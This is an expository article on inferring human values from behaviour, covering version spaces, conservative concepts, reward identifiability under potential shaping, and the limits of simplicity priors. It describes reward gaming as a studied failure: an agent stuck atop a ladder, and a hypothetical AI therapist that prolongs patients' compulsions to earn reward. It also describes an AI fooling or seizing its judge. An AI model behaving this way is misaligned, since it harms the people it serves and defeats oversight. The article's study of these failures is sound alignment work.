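# Inferring human values while assuming as little as possible

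## What does it mean to infer as little as possible about a person's values?

Value learning is the study of how an artificial system can work out what people want from evidence such as their choices, demonstrations and ratings. Researchers took it up because satisfactory goals proved very hard to write by hand, and small errors in them can lead to bad results. The forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* connects value learning to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Within this approach, the essay distinguishes imitating a person, which can at best match that person's performance, from learning what the person cares about. A system that has learned this could do better than the person, but only if it can tell which of the person's actions were mistakes.

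Evidence about a person's values is nearly always consistent with several explanations. Someone who takes the bus every morning may like the bus, dislike driving, want to save money, or not know about the train. Many practical methods choose one explanation anyway, often the simplest or the most likely under some prior assumption, and the system then acts as though that explanation were correct. A smaller body of work studies what a learner can conclude without choosing one. This work is spread across learning theory, economics, inverse reinforcement learning and AI alignment research, and has no single accepted name.

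### Hypotheses, choices and the consistent set

A *value hypothesis* is one candidate account of what the person values. It may be a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, or a reward function, which scores states or actions, or just a rule that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. The *hypothesis class* contains all the value hypotheses that the learner considers. Suppose, for example, that a traveller scores every journey by the formula

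score = w × speed + (1 − w) × saving,

where speed and saving are points for how fast and how cheap the journey is, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Each value of w is a value hypothesis, and the interval from 0 to 1 is the hypothesis class. The learner knows the formula but not w.

Behaviour is evidence about w only when combined with a *choice model*, an assumption about how values lead to behaviour. In the simplest choice model, the traveller always takes the journey with the higher score. Others allow for random error or systematic mistakes. A choice model can also be implicit in a proposal. For example, in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader proposed learning first from what people say about how they want their lives to go. The essay's author replied that this amounts to a model of human error in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except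 when they say this. He thought it better than most such models but still open to doubt, because people who ask not to be manipulated might have been better off hearing the system's arguments about what they care about.

The traveller now makes two choices between journeys, where (4, 1) means a journey with speed 4 and saving 1. The traveller chooses (4, 1) over (2, 2). The first journey scores 4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w and the second scores 2 for any w, so w must be at least 1/3. The traveller also chooses (1, 4) over (3, 1). These score 4 − 3w and 1 + 2w, so w can be at most 3/5.

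The weights from 1/3 to 3/5 make up the *consistent set*, meaning the value hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far. Learning theorists call it the version space, econometricians the identified set, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning the feasible reward set. The University of Minnesota Duluth lecture notes *Concept Learning* describe the most literal way to find it, listing every hypothesis in the class and striking out each one that disagrees with a training example. Infinitely many weights can't be listed one by one, but solving two inequalities gives the same set.

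A problem is *realizable* if the true value hypothesis is in the hypothesis class. The journey problem might not be realizable. The traveller might also care about comfort, and might have taken (4, 1) because the fast train had free seats. Then no value of w describes this person correctly, but the values from 1/3 to 3/5 still fit both choices. A failure of realizability can go undetected as long as some wrong hypothesis fits the observed choices.

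### Three ways of being minimal

Researchers who want to infer as little as possible have meant different things by it.

Under the *smallest-set rule*, a learner approves only what lies in the smallest acceptable set that covers the approved examples. Learning theorists call this the closure algorithm. For example, a table in Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* describes four days by sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast, and records whether a man named Aldo enjoyed his favourite sport on each. He enjoyed it on three days, which were all sunny and warm with a strong wind but varied in everything else. If a hypothesis may either fix an attribute's value or leave it open, the smallest set that covers those three days is "sunny, warm, strong wind". The learner wouldn't approve a sunny, warm day with a light wind, even though Aldo might well enjoy it, because none of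 the three days had a light wind.

The University of Auckland slides *Concept Learning* (2017) state that if the class contains the true concept and the data contain no errors, no negative example can force this cautious learner to take back an approval. The slides add "Big If" after this condition. There must also be a single smallest set, and the Duluth notes warn that some classes contain several most specific hypotheses. If a class contains only "weekdays" and "sunny days", for example, a sunny Tuesday fits both, and neither set contains the other. Whether such a cautious learner ever approves enough depends on the structure of the class.

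Under the *agreement rule*, a learner asserts a preference only if every hypothesis in the consistent set implies it, and otherwise abstains. For example, the traveller has never had to compare the journeys (5, 1) and (1, 2), which score 1 + 4w and 2 − w. The first scores higher whenever w is above 1/5. Every weight in the consistent set, which runs from 1/3 to 3/5, meets that condition, so the learner asserts that the traveller prefers (5, 1). It cannot determine how strong the preference is, because the difference in scores ranges from 2/3 of a point at w = 1/3 to 2 points at w = 3/5.

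For (3, 2) against (2, 3) the scores are 2 + w and 3 − w, so the first option scores higher only if w exceeds 1/2. The consistent set contains weights on both sides of 1/2, so the learner abstains. This pair is also the more useful one to ask the traveller about, because an answer would cut the interval at 1/2. An answer about (5, 1) and (1, 2) would leave the interval unchanged if it agreed with the prediction. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a learning framework built on this rule, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), in which the learner outputs a special symbol when its plausible hypotheses disagree and a human then supplies the answer.

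The *maximum-entropy rule* is to choose the distribution over behaviour with the highest entropy among those that match chosen statistics of the evidence. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Suppose a commuter has three routes with speeds 1, 2 and 3, and we know only that their average speed over many trips was 2. The commuter may always have taken the middle route (entropy 0), divided the trips equally between the slow and fast routes (1 bit), or used all three equally often (about 1.58 bits). The rule selects the equal three-way split. According to Taylor and colleagues, Ziebart and colleagues used this rule in 2008 to turn inverse reinforcement learning into a well-posed optimisation problem. However, the rule gives a definite answer even when the evidence doesn't determine one. In this example, it gives the middle route a probability of one third, although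 the record is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

The smallest-set rule and the agreement rule approve exactly the same cases when some hypothesis fits the data and the overlap of any two sets in the class is itself in the class, as it is for the weather rules. The smallest covering set is then the set of cases that every consistent hypothesis accepts. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of instances that are "unambiguously positive". The two rules still differ in how they treat the cases they do not approve. Aldo disliked the one rainy, cold day in the table, so every consistent hypothesis requires either sun or warmth. An agreement learner therefore rejects all rainy, cold days and abstains on the sunny, warm day with a light wind. A smallest-set learner withholds approval from both without distinguishing between them.

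Unlike the usual approach, the smallest-set and agreement rules also need no prior, because they depend on which hypotheses are in the class and not on how probable each one is. Taylor and colleagues list what a designer must specify before a system can learn a utility function and maximise its expected value: a representation of the states of the world, a prior over utility functions (a probability for each one before any evidence comes in), and a model relating utility functions to observations. The two rules still need the class of hypotheses and, where the evidence is choices rather than labels, the choice model.

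### Minimal is not the same as simple

None of these rules requires the learner to prefer the simplest hypothesis, and doing so would often lead to a different conclusion. The simplest weight between 1/3 and 3/5 is surely 1/2, which counts speed and saving equally. A learner that adopted it would conclude that the traveller is indifferent between (3, 2) and (2, 3), but neither choice gives any reason to believe that. In the weather table, the simplest rules that separate Aldo's good days from his bad one are the single conditions "sunny" and "warm". Under either rule, many days unlike any he enjoyed would count as good.

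Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an AI safety proposal on the contrast in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He imagines a person with a numerical concept in mind who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit the concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules are consistent with all seven answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Yudkowsky's description |
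|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Conservative but not simple |

Yudkowsky wants a boundary that is simple and accepts as few instances as possible. The last row shows why he needs both conditions. A learner free to use any set would return the four examples and never approve a fifth number. The simplicity condition therefore limits which sets the learner can choose from, as a hypothesis class does, and "smallest" is defined only once that class is fixed. If the class holds only ranges of odd numbers, the smallest-set rule returns the nine numbers in the second row. With ranges of primes added it returns seven, and with every finite set added it returns four.

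Taylor and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest description of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones. The smallest possible concept contains only the 10,000 scanned originals, and because the system cannot reproduce those to the precision of the scan, it would report that it cannot make a screwdriver. They want a concept that is neither the smallest nor the simplest possible, but say it is unclear whether such "conservative concepts" form a natural kind.

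The argument against the simplest rule is that it can fail under strong optimisation. A classifier that accepts all odd numbers may work well for years if its inputs resemble 3 and 19. But a system that searches for the best available instance can end up choosing −1 or 9^999 if that number scores well on some other criterion. Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

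Yudkowsky illustrates this with an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from other things may also cover microscopic molecular smiley faces, and a given amount of matter yields far more of those than of people. A conservative concept might cover only smiles on human heads experiencing pleasure. Arbital does not present this as a solution, since a system with the conservative concept might still administer heroin, an existing drug known to produce the desired expression. Arbital claims only that this outcome is closer to the intended one than a world of molecular smileys.

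### The burrito problem

The same article sets a more modest task, in which a powerful AI must make a burrito that is really a burrito and is safe to eat. The designers show it five burritos as positive examples and five other objects as negative examples. A learner that looks for the simplest rule separating the two groups has no reason to add "and not poisonous" unless one of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. If the designers include one laced with botulinum toxin, the learner may still fail to exclude ricin, and if they add ricin, it may fail to exclude radioactive iodine-131. The designers would therefore have to think of every poison beforehand. A conservative learner should need much less from them. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a tight boundary around them would exclude even the poisons that nobody thought of.

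Yudkowsky wants the concept's boundary to go around the burritos themselves, which cause the sensory data, rather than around the images, because two burritos can look identical to a camera even if only one would kill the person who eats it. He also applies the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine that assembles burritos, because people usually make burritos by cooking. If an unusual step seems better on other grounds, the system could flag it for the user to check. According to Arbital, the main weakness of relying on the conservative boundary for safety is that a strong optimiser may find whatever dangerous instance the boundary still admits.

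*Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a forum post on the same burrito task, replaces the hard boundary with a probability distribution b, which the learner estimates as one from which the training burritos might have come. Let f be the distribution of burritos that the machine would make. The "bits of unnaturalness" of f, written N, are the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of f(x)/b(x) over all burritos x. Since f(x) is never more than 2^N times b(x), the expected value of any non-negative cost under f is at most 2^N times its expected value under b. If the machine can print only one in a million natural burritos, N is about 20 and the expected cost of its burritos is at most about a million times that of ordinary ones, which is a weak guarantee unless ordinary burritos are very safe.

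Even so, a low limit on N may stop the machine from acting at all. The post concedes that every new method of making burritos produces some that the old methods would hardly ever have produced, and it gives no clear way to decide which departures are harmless.

### Is this only a cautious classifier?

Readers of Yudkowsky's article asked whether the proposal amounted to anything new. Machine learning already has methods for problems in which a false positive (accepting something bad) costs more than a false negative (rejecting something good). One commenter on Arbital wrote the supposed equivalent out as a quantity for the learner to minimise:

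100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × regularisation,

where regularisation is a penalty on complicated rules and λ sets its weight. A reply in the thread pointed out that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid false positives. The trouble, it went on, is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The learner then lacks the information to recover what the person meant, and its best course is to stay very close to the approved examples.

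The number example supports the reply. All four rules in the table classify the seven labelled numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero for every rule. The rules therefore differ only in the complexity term, and "all odd numbers" scores best. Raising the factor of 100 to a million would change nothing, because it multiplies only mistakes on labelled cases, and there are none. To make the formula favour the smaller rules, the designers would also have to count errors on unlabelled numbers, which they can't do without labels. The commenter who wrote the formula conceded that if conservative concepts differ from cautious classifiers, the difference would lie in detecting ambiguity, as KWIK learners do.

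Another reader thought that training on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a classifier, might already produce more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues doubted this because in 2016 many models trained on such examples could still be fooled by new ones, and because people can have trouble labelling the strangest cases correctly.

Taylor and colleagues also retell a well-known parable about unnoticed ambiguity. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it has learned to detect brightness. An agreement learner would have abstained on a bright picture of an American tank and asked for a label, but only if its hypothesis class contained both "tank type" and "brightness". Designers using such a learner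 no longer need to think of every misleading example, but they still need a class wide enough to contain the distinction that matters, and nobody in the parable had thought of that distinction until afterwards.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the designers need not build in conservatism at all. In a comment on the burrito article, Christiano (2016) separated two situations. In the first, the designers hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and he had no hope of that. In the second, a burrito is by definition whatever some actual checking process would accept given enough time, and the designers only want the AI to avoid mistakes. In that situation, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high score by making definite burritos, so it already has a reason to be careful.

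Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI could not seize control of or fool with a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano granted that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought that one modestly stronger than the AI would probably be enough. If the judge checks only one burrito in a hundred, it can use fifty times as much computation on each check as the AI used to make the burrito. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach. His argument makes conservative concepts unnecessary only if such a judge exists.

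### Keeping more than one choice model

Unlike the burrito learner, which receives labels, a learner that watches behaviour also needs a model of how the person makes choices. Somebody suggested an early form of minimal inference for this case too. The suggestion concerned what Christiano called the "easy" goal inference problem, which is to work out what a person wants given unlimited data and computing power. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* argues that this problem is still very hard even for a human who makes relatively simple decisions in a toy universe.

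A participant in a forum discussion doubted that anyone could model human irrationality well enough, and pointed out that no feedback would reveal a wrong answer. There is nothing to check an inferred value system against, whereas a prediction of behaviour can be compared with what the person does next. The same writer thought a more conservative method might be possible. It would assume only a class of priors and models of irrationality, rather than a particular one of each, and would still secure some utility "in a minimax fashion", which means choosing the action whose worst result across the class is best.

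The journey example shows how such caution limits what the learner can conclude. Suppose the learner also admits a choice model in which one of the traveller's two choices may have been a mistake. A weight now stays in the consistent set if it fits either choice, so it need only be at least 1/3 or at most 3/5, which is true of every weight from 0 to 1. The learner can no longer conclude that the traveller prefers (5, 1) to (1, 2), because the weight could be below 1/5. It can still conclude that (3, 3) is better than (2, 2), but this holds for every w, so the learner could have concluded it before the traveller chose anything.

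## What do choices leave undetermined, even with unlimited data?

In the journey example, the learner lacked only one number, and further choices could narrow it down. With a wider hypothesis class, the learner may be unable to determine part of the answer, however many choices it observes. Rawat and Rust (2026) count this among the basic problems that econometrics and machine learning share in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The kind of choice and the choice model determine how much remains unknown, and whether that matters depends on what the system will do with the answer.

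### Choices between single outcomes

Suppose a diner prefers curry to soup and soup to salad. Utilities of 2 for curry, 1 for soup and 0 for salad fit this ranking, and so do 100, 1 and 0. A choice between dishes depends only on which utility is larger, so any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits the diner's choices also fits them, however many meals we observe.

Lotteries reveal more, if the diner maximises expected utility. Offered either soup or a coin toss between curry and salad, a diner with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 is indifferent, because the toss is worth 1 on average. With utilities of 100, 1 and 0 the toss is worth 50 and the diner takes it. A learner can vary the probability p of getting curry until the diner is indifferent between the lottery and the soup. At that point

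u(soup) = p × u(curry) + (1 − p) × u(salad).

Once we pick numbers for curry and salad, p fixes the number for soup, and the same procedure fixes every other dish. Only the zero and the unit of the scale remain free, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result says that choices among lotteries determine utility up to a shift and a positive rescaling.

The arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale don't affect any choice made for this diner. The unit would matter to a system that added two diners' utilities, because doubling all of one diner's utilities would double that diner's influence on the total.

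An agreement learner that has seen only choices between dishes can still infer a few preferences between lotteries. If curry ranks above salad, a 60% chance of curry, with salad otherwise, is better than a 50% chance, whatever the utilities. The learner must abstain when comparing soup with the coin toss.

### Choices that lead to further choices

Much behaviour consists of actions that affect which actions are available later. Researchers usually model it as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state (the *dynamics*), a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The person favours a high total reward, with the reward at the second step multiplied by γ, the reward at the third by γ², and so on. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and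 in the ideal case unlimited observation reveals it completely.

Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the places to which the action may lead. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change in 1999 under the name *potential shaping* and proved that it never alters which policies are best. The reason is a cancellation. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step, which counts with weight γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, and the last term shrinks to nothing because it carries an ever higher power of γ. Only −Φ(s₀) survives. The person is already in s₀ and can't change that amount, so all policies keep their order.

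For example, suppose that each hour a person is either at home or in a café, and can stay or switch. Let γ be 0.9. Here are two rewards for this person:

| Action | Presence reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go from home to the café | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in the café | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the café for home | 0 | −10 |

Someone with the presence reward enjoys being in the café, while someone with the arrival reward is delighted to get there, feels nothing while sitting there and hates to leave. Setting Φ to 0 at home and 10 in the café turns the presence reward into the arrival reward, even though the two seem to describe different people. The reward for going to the café becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10, and the reward for staying there becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Starting from home, going to the café and staying there totals 10 under either reward, and switching places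 every hour totals about 5.26.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward under two common choice models. In both models, the person makes random errors, and worse actions are less likely. The models are *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the odds between two actions depend exponentially on how much better one is than the other, and the maximum-entropy model. The result assumes that the reward depends only on state and action, and that the learner knows the person's policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the size of the errors.

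For the maximum-entropy model the argument is short. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, and let the errors have unit size. The model then implies that log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability of action a in state s, equals R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Observed choices determine the first term but do not constrain V. Any function we choose for V gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, and any two such rewards differ by a shaping term. One number per state therefore stays undetermined.

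A person who never errs reveals less, because random errors carry information about the strength of preferences. If the café-goer always goes to the café and always stays, the reward for leaving could be slightly too low to make leaving worthwhile, or it could be −1,000. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Even this result assumes that the person sometimes takes every optimal action. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

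### What narrows the gap

Observing the same person under another discount factor helps distinguish the two rewards. At γ = 0.9, staying in the café is better than leaving by exactly 1 point under both rewards, so a Boltzmann-rational person with unit errors stays about 73% of the time either way. Suppose the person now expects the outing to end soon, so that γ falls to 0.5. Staying is still better by 1 point under the presence reward, but it is better by 5 points under the arrival reward, and the person would then stay more than 99% of the time. Both sets of observations together would determine all four rewards up to a constant added to each.

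A change in the dynamics can also make the rewards lead to different behaviour. Suppose the bus to the café becomes unreliable, so that setting out succeeds only half the time. Someone with the presence reward still stays in the café once there. The arrival reward now gives 10 points for every attempt to set out, even if it fails. Going home loses 10 points, but getting back takes two attempts on average, which give 20 points in total, so a person with this reward would keep leaving the café to set out again. Skalse and colleagues report that Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) both found less ambiguity after combining behaviour from several tasks.

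If the learner knows the reward of one action in every state, choices determine all the other rewards. A shaping term that leaves the known rewards unchanged must satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] in every state, where s′ follows the known action. The largest absolute value of Φ is then at most γ times itself, which is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere. In the café example, knowing that staying at home and leaving the café are both worth 0 rules out the arrival reward.

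Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this "anchor action" assumption to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang also proves that a standard econometric model of repeated choice and the maximum-entropy model of inverse reinforcement learning yield the same choice probabilities, so the result holds in both fields. The assumption is risky because a designer who gets the anchor's reward wrong still infers a reward that predicts the behaviour perfectly in the original environment, so nothing there would reveal the mistake.

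People can also compare *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues suppose that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference in their total reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If people compare trajectories of any length, including empty ones, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. For example, comparing an hour spent going to the café with an hour spent staying there would distinguish the presence reward from the arrival reward, because the two hours differ by 0 points under the presence reward and by 10 under the arrival reward.

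But comparisons of complete histories that all start at home can't distinguish the two, because each history has the same total under both. In general, comparisons of complete histories can't detect any shaping in which Φ has the same value at all starting states. Comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the totals, so they also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, and in some environments much more.

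Combining sources of data helps when they leave different things undetermined, but Skalse and colleagues found that, within a single environment, most of the sources they studied leave similar things undetermined.

### Which gaps are harmless?

A system often doesn't need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless for a given use if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same answer for that use. This applies the agreement rule to the task instead of to the reward. A learner that can't tell the presence reward from the arrival reward can still conclude that the best plan for the person is to go to the café and stay there, as long as γ and the dynamics don't change.

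Most of the data sources they examine pass this test when the aim is to find the best policy in the environment where the learner observed the person. The main exception is comparisons made without errors. For example, knowing that the diner prefers curry to soup and soup to salad doesn't tell us whether the diner would give up soup for a chance of curry. The system has to make such choices when its actions have uncertain results.

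Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project in which Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. The recommendations were for the same sort of trip as those in the data. Economists more often want to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed. Gillingham and colleagues, for example, estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars to work out the effects of much lower taxes on new ones, although those taxes had varied little in the past. In such cases, two rewards that fit the data equally well may give different predictions.

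Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from behaviour in one environment can be badly wrong in another if rewards may depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Behaviour then reveals only the average reward of each action. Suppose a bus is late on half of all days, and a passenger values a punctual ride at 1 and a late one at 0. A learner could instead infer −99 for a punctual ride and 100 for a late one, since both pairs average 0.5. In a city where the bus is always late, this learner would value the bus at 100 when its true value is 0. In general, the learned reward can have any average value for every action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. Restricting the class to rewards that depend only on the state and action prevents this failure, but the example of the unreliable bus to the café shows that others remain possible.

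### Mistaking a means for an end

These theorems also assume that the learner has the right choice model. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a plausible way to get that model wrong. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she enjoys vegetables or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

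The same problem arises when people compare short stretches of behaviour. A chess player shown two sequences of moves will prefer the one that leads to a winning position, even if neither contains a win. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore models the person as scoring a stretch by the sum of its rewards plus V, the future reward the person expects from the final state. Common methods of reward learning leave out V.

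Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same state s, one to x and the other to y. The person's scores are r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y). Since r(s) cancels, the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y), the difference in how promising the two states are. The learner's choice model has no V, so the learner treats this as a difference in reward, meaning how good each state is in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if such comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant.

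This can be harmful even though the system would move towards things that people consider promising, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. An agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or it can move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state.

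Let ε be 1/8 and M be 21. A full cycle then takes ten steps on average (eight in the common state and one in each of the others) and earns −1 + 21 = 20, or 2 points per step. No policy does better. Solving for V gives the learned reward, with the constant chosen so that the common state has 0:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16 |
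| Terminal goal | 21 | 19 |

Under the learned reward, the cycle earns 16 + 19 = 35 points in ten steps, or 3.5 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 16 per step. So the trained agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce.

Even a small amount of V in the learned reward can have this effect. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and V, with these numbers the agent gets stuck when V's weight is above about 19%. With ε at 1/100 and M at 1,000, a weight of just over 1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive weight, some large M and small ε produce the same failure.

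Potential shaping also gives credit for reaching promising states, but it doesn't change the best policies because it takes the credit back when the agent leaves or lingers. A reward equal to V gives the credit again at every visit. Knox and colleagues (2024), whom Marklund and colleagues mention, found that the best policies also don't change if the learner mistakes each action's *advantage*, meaning how far it falls short of the best action, for its reward. This is because the advantage is the true reward after shaping with Φ = V. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, however, agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

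Something similar happened in Atari experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues give a more worrying hypothetical case, an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose training might reward it whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Since a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, the therapist could earn the most reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely.

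Their theorem about small admixtures covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact weighted averages of this kind. They expect problems when the states people really want are hard to revisit and promising but unpleasant states are easy to revisit.

A wider choice model can avoid the problem. Marklund and Van Roy have the learner estimate r and V together. Two stretches that end in the same state have the same V at the end, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards along the way. They prove that if a person ranks short stretches by the long-run futures they imagine will follow, the recovered r ranks long-run futures as that person does. This holds even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong, because the errors end up in V. The method also works for people who judge only by past reward. Including V therefore has no downside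 with unlimited data, but it leaves more to estimate when data is limited.

### Without a choice model

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can conclude if it has no choice model at all. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including every bias and limitation. The learner has to infer planner and reward together. To separate this problem from any shortage of data, they let the learner know the person's policy perfectly. For someone who always goes to the café and stays there, at least three explanations fit:

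- The person likes the café and is rational.
- The person hates the café and is anti-rational, always choosing the worst available action.
- The person has no preferences (the reward is zero everywhere), and the planner simply outputs this behaviour whatever the reward.

All three predict the same action in every situation. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that watching a perfectly rational person under all possible dynamics determines the reward, except for its scale and an added constant. That method fails here because a planner of the last sort can reproduce the behaviour in all those environments too, and it is compatible with every reward function. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that any policy the system follows has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function that has not been ruled out. Regret is the shortfall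 from the best achievable result.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a learner can't rule out the anti-rational person and the person without preferences by favouring simple explanations, even though both seem contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

1. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy. Any pair that fits therefore contains a full description of the behaviour, and can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
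2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that fits. One way is to wrap it in a planner that ignores its input and to add a reward of zero. Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner gives another such pair. All of these are close to the minimum complexity.
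3. Take any pair at all, including the one that describes the person correctly. Replace the reward R by −R, and the planner by one that first reverses the sign of its input. The two reversals cancel, the behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer.
4. A pair that matches our own judgement of what people want and where they go wrong is probably much more complex than the pairs in step 2.

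Because of step 3, a learner using the agreement rule can never assert that anything is better than anything else. If the consistent set contains both R and −R, then for every preference that one implies, the other implies the reverse. A smallest-set learner avoids this only by taking approvals at face value, which already assumes something about how people's judgements reflect their values.

### How far does the argument reach?

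Complexity depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Somebody could design a language in which the correct planner and reward have the shortest program, so that a preference for simplicity would select them, but the designer would need to know the answer beforehand. The argument therefore counts against a general preference for short descriptions, but not against priors that contain real information about people.

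*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers other measures of simplicity in an appendix to its longer version. One counts running time as well as length. This seems to penalise the planner that rewards whatever the person does, since it must simulate the person once for every possible action. But a slightly longer planner can recognise this reward and run the simulation only once, which removes most of the penalty. Another suggestion is to require the planner and reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the simplest degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

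Mindermann and Armstrong present step 4 as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to contain many such details. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person sometimes judges it differently on different occasions. Even if the conjecture is false, step 3 still stands, and it is more damaging than step 4 because it leaves the learner unable to tell good from bad.

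Yet people do work out each other's preferences, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. Assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards rules out the anti-rational café-goer, but assuming that they are nearly rational doesn't rule out the others. A person with no preferences can't fall short of them, and a person whose reward is 1 for whatever they actually do is perfectly rational. Both have zero regret, which is less than any realistic account of a human being would imply.

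The learner therefore needs an assumption about how the planner uses the reward. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the earlier theorem applies again and the policy determines the reward up to shaping. If the learner doesn't know the size of the errors, it can't recover the scale of the reward either, because doubling every reward and halving the person's sensitivity to reward leaves the policy unchanged. Boltzmann rationality is also too strong an assumption for people, whose mistakes are often systematic. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that somebody will find much weaker assumptions that still allow a learner to infer the rest from data.

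Evidence other than behaviour might help too. In an example from the longer version, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, Bob bets as though his were stronger, and she calls. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. If we could read the procedure in her head and saw that it estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to establish for a program and harder for a brain.

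### Simplicity once the choice model is fixed

A preference for simplicity becomes much safer once the learner has a choice model. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) keep the maximum-entropy model fixed and let the reward change from one time step to the next. This increases the ambiguity, because V is unknown for every state at every step. They reduce it by looking for a reward that switches as rarely as possible.

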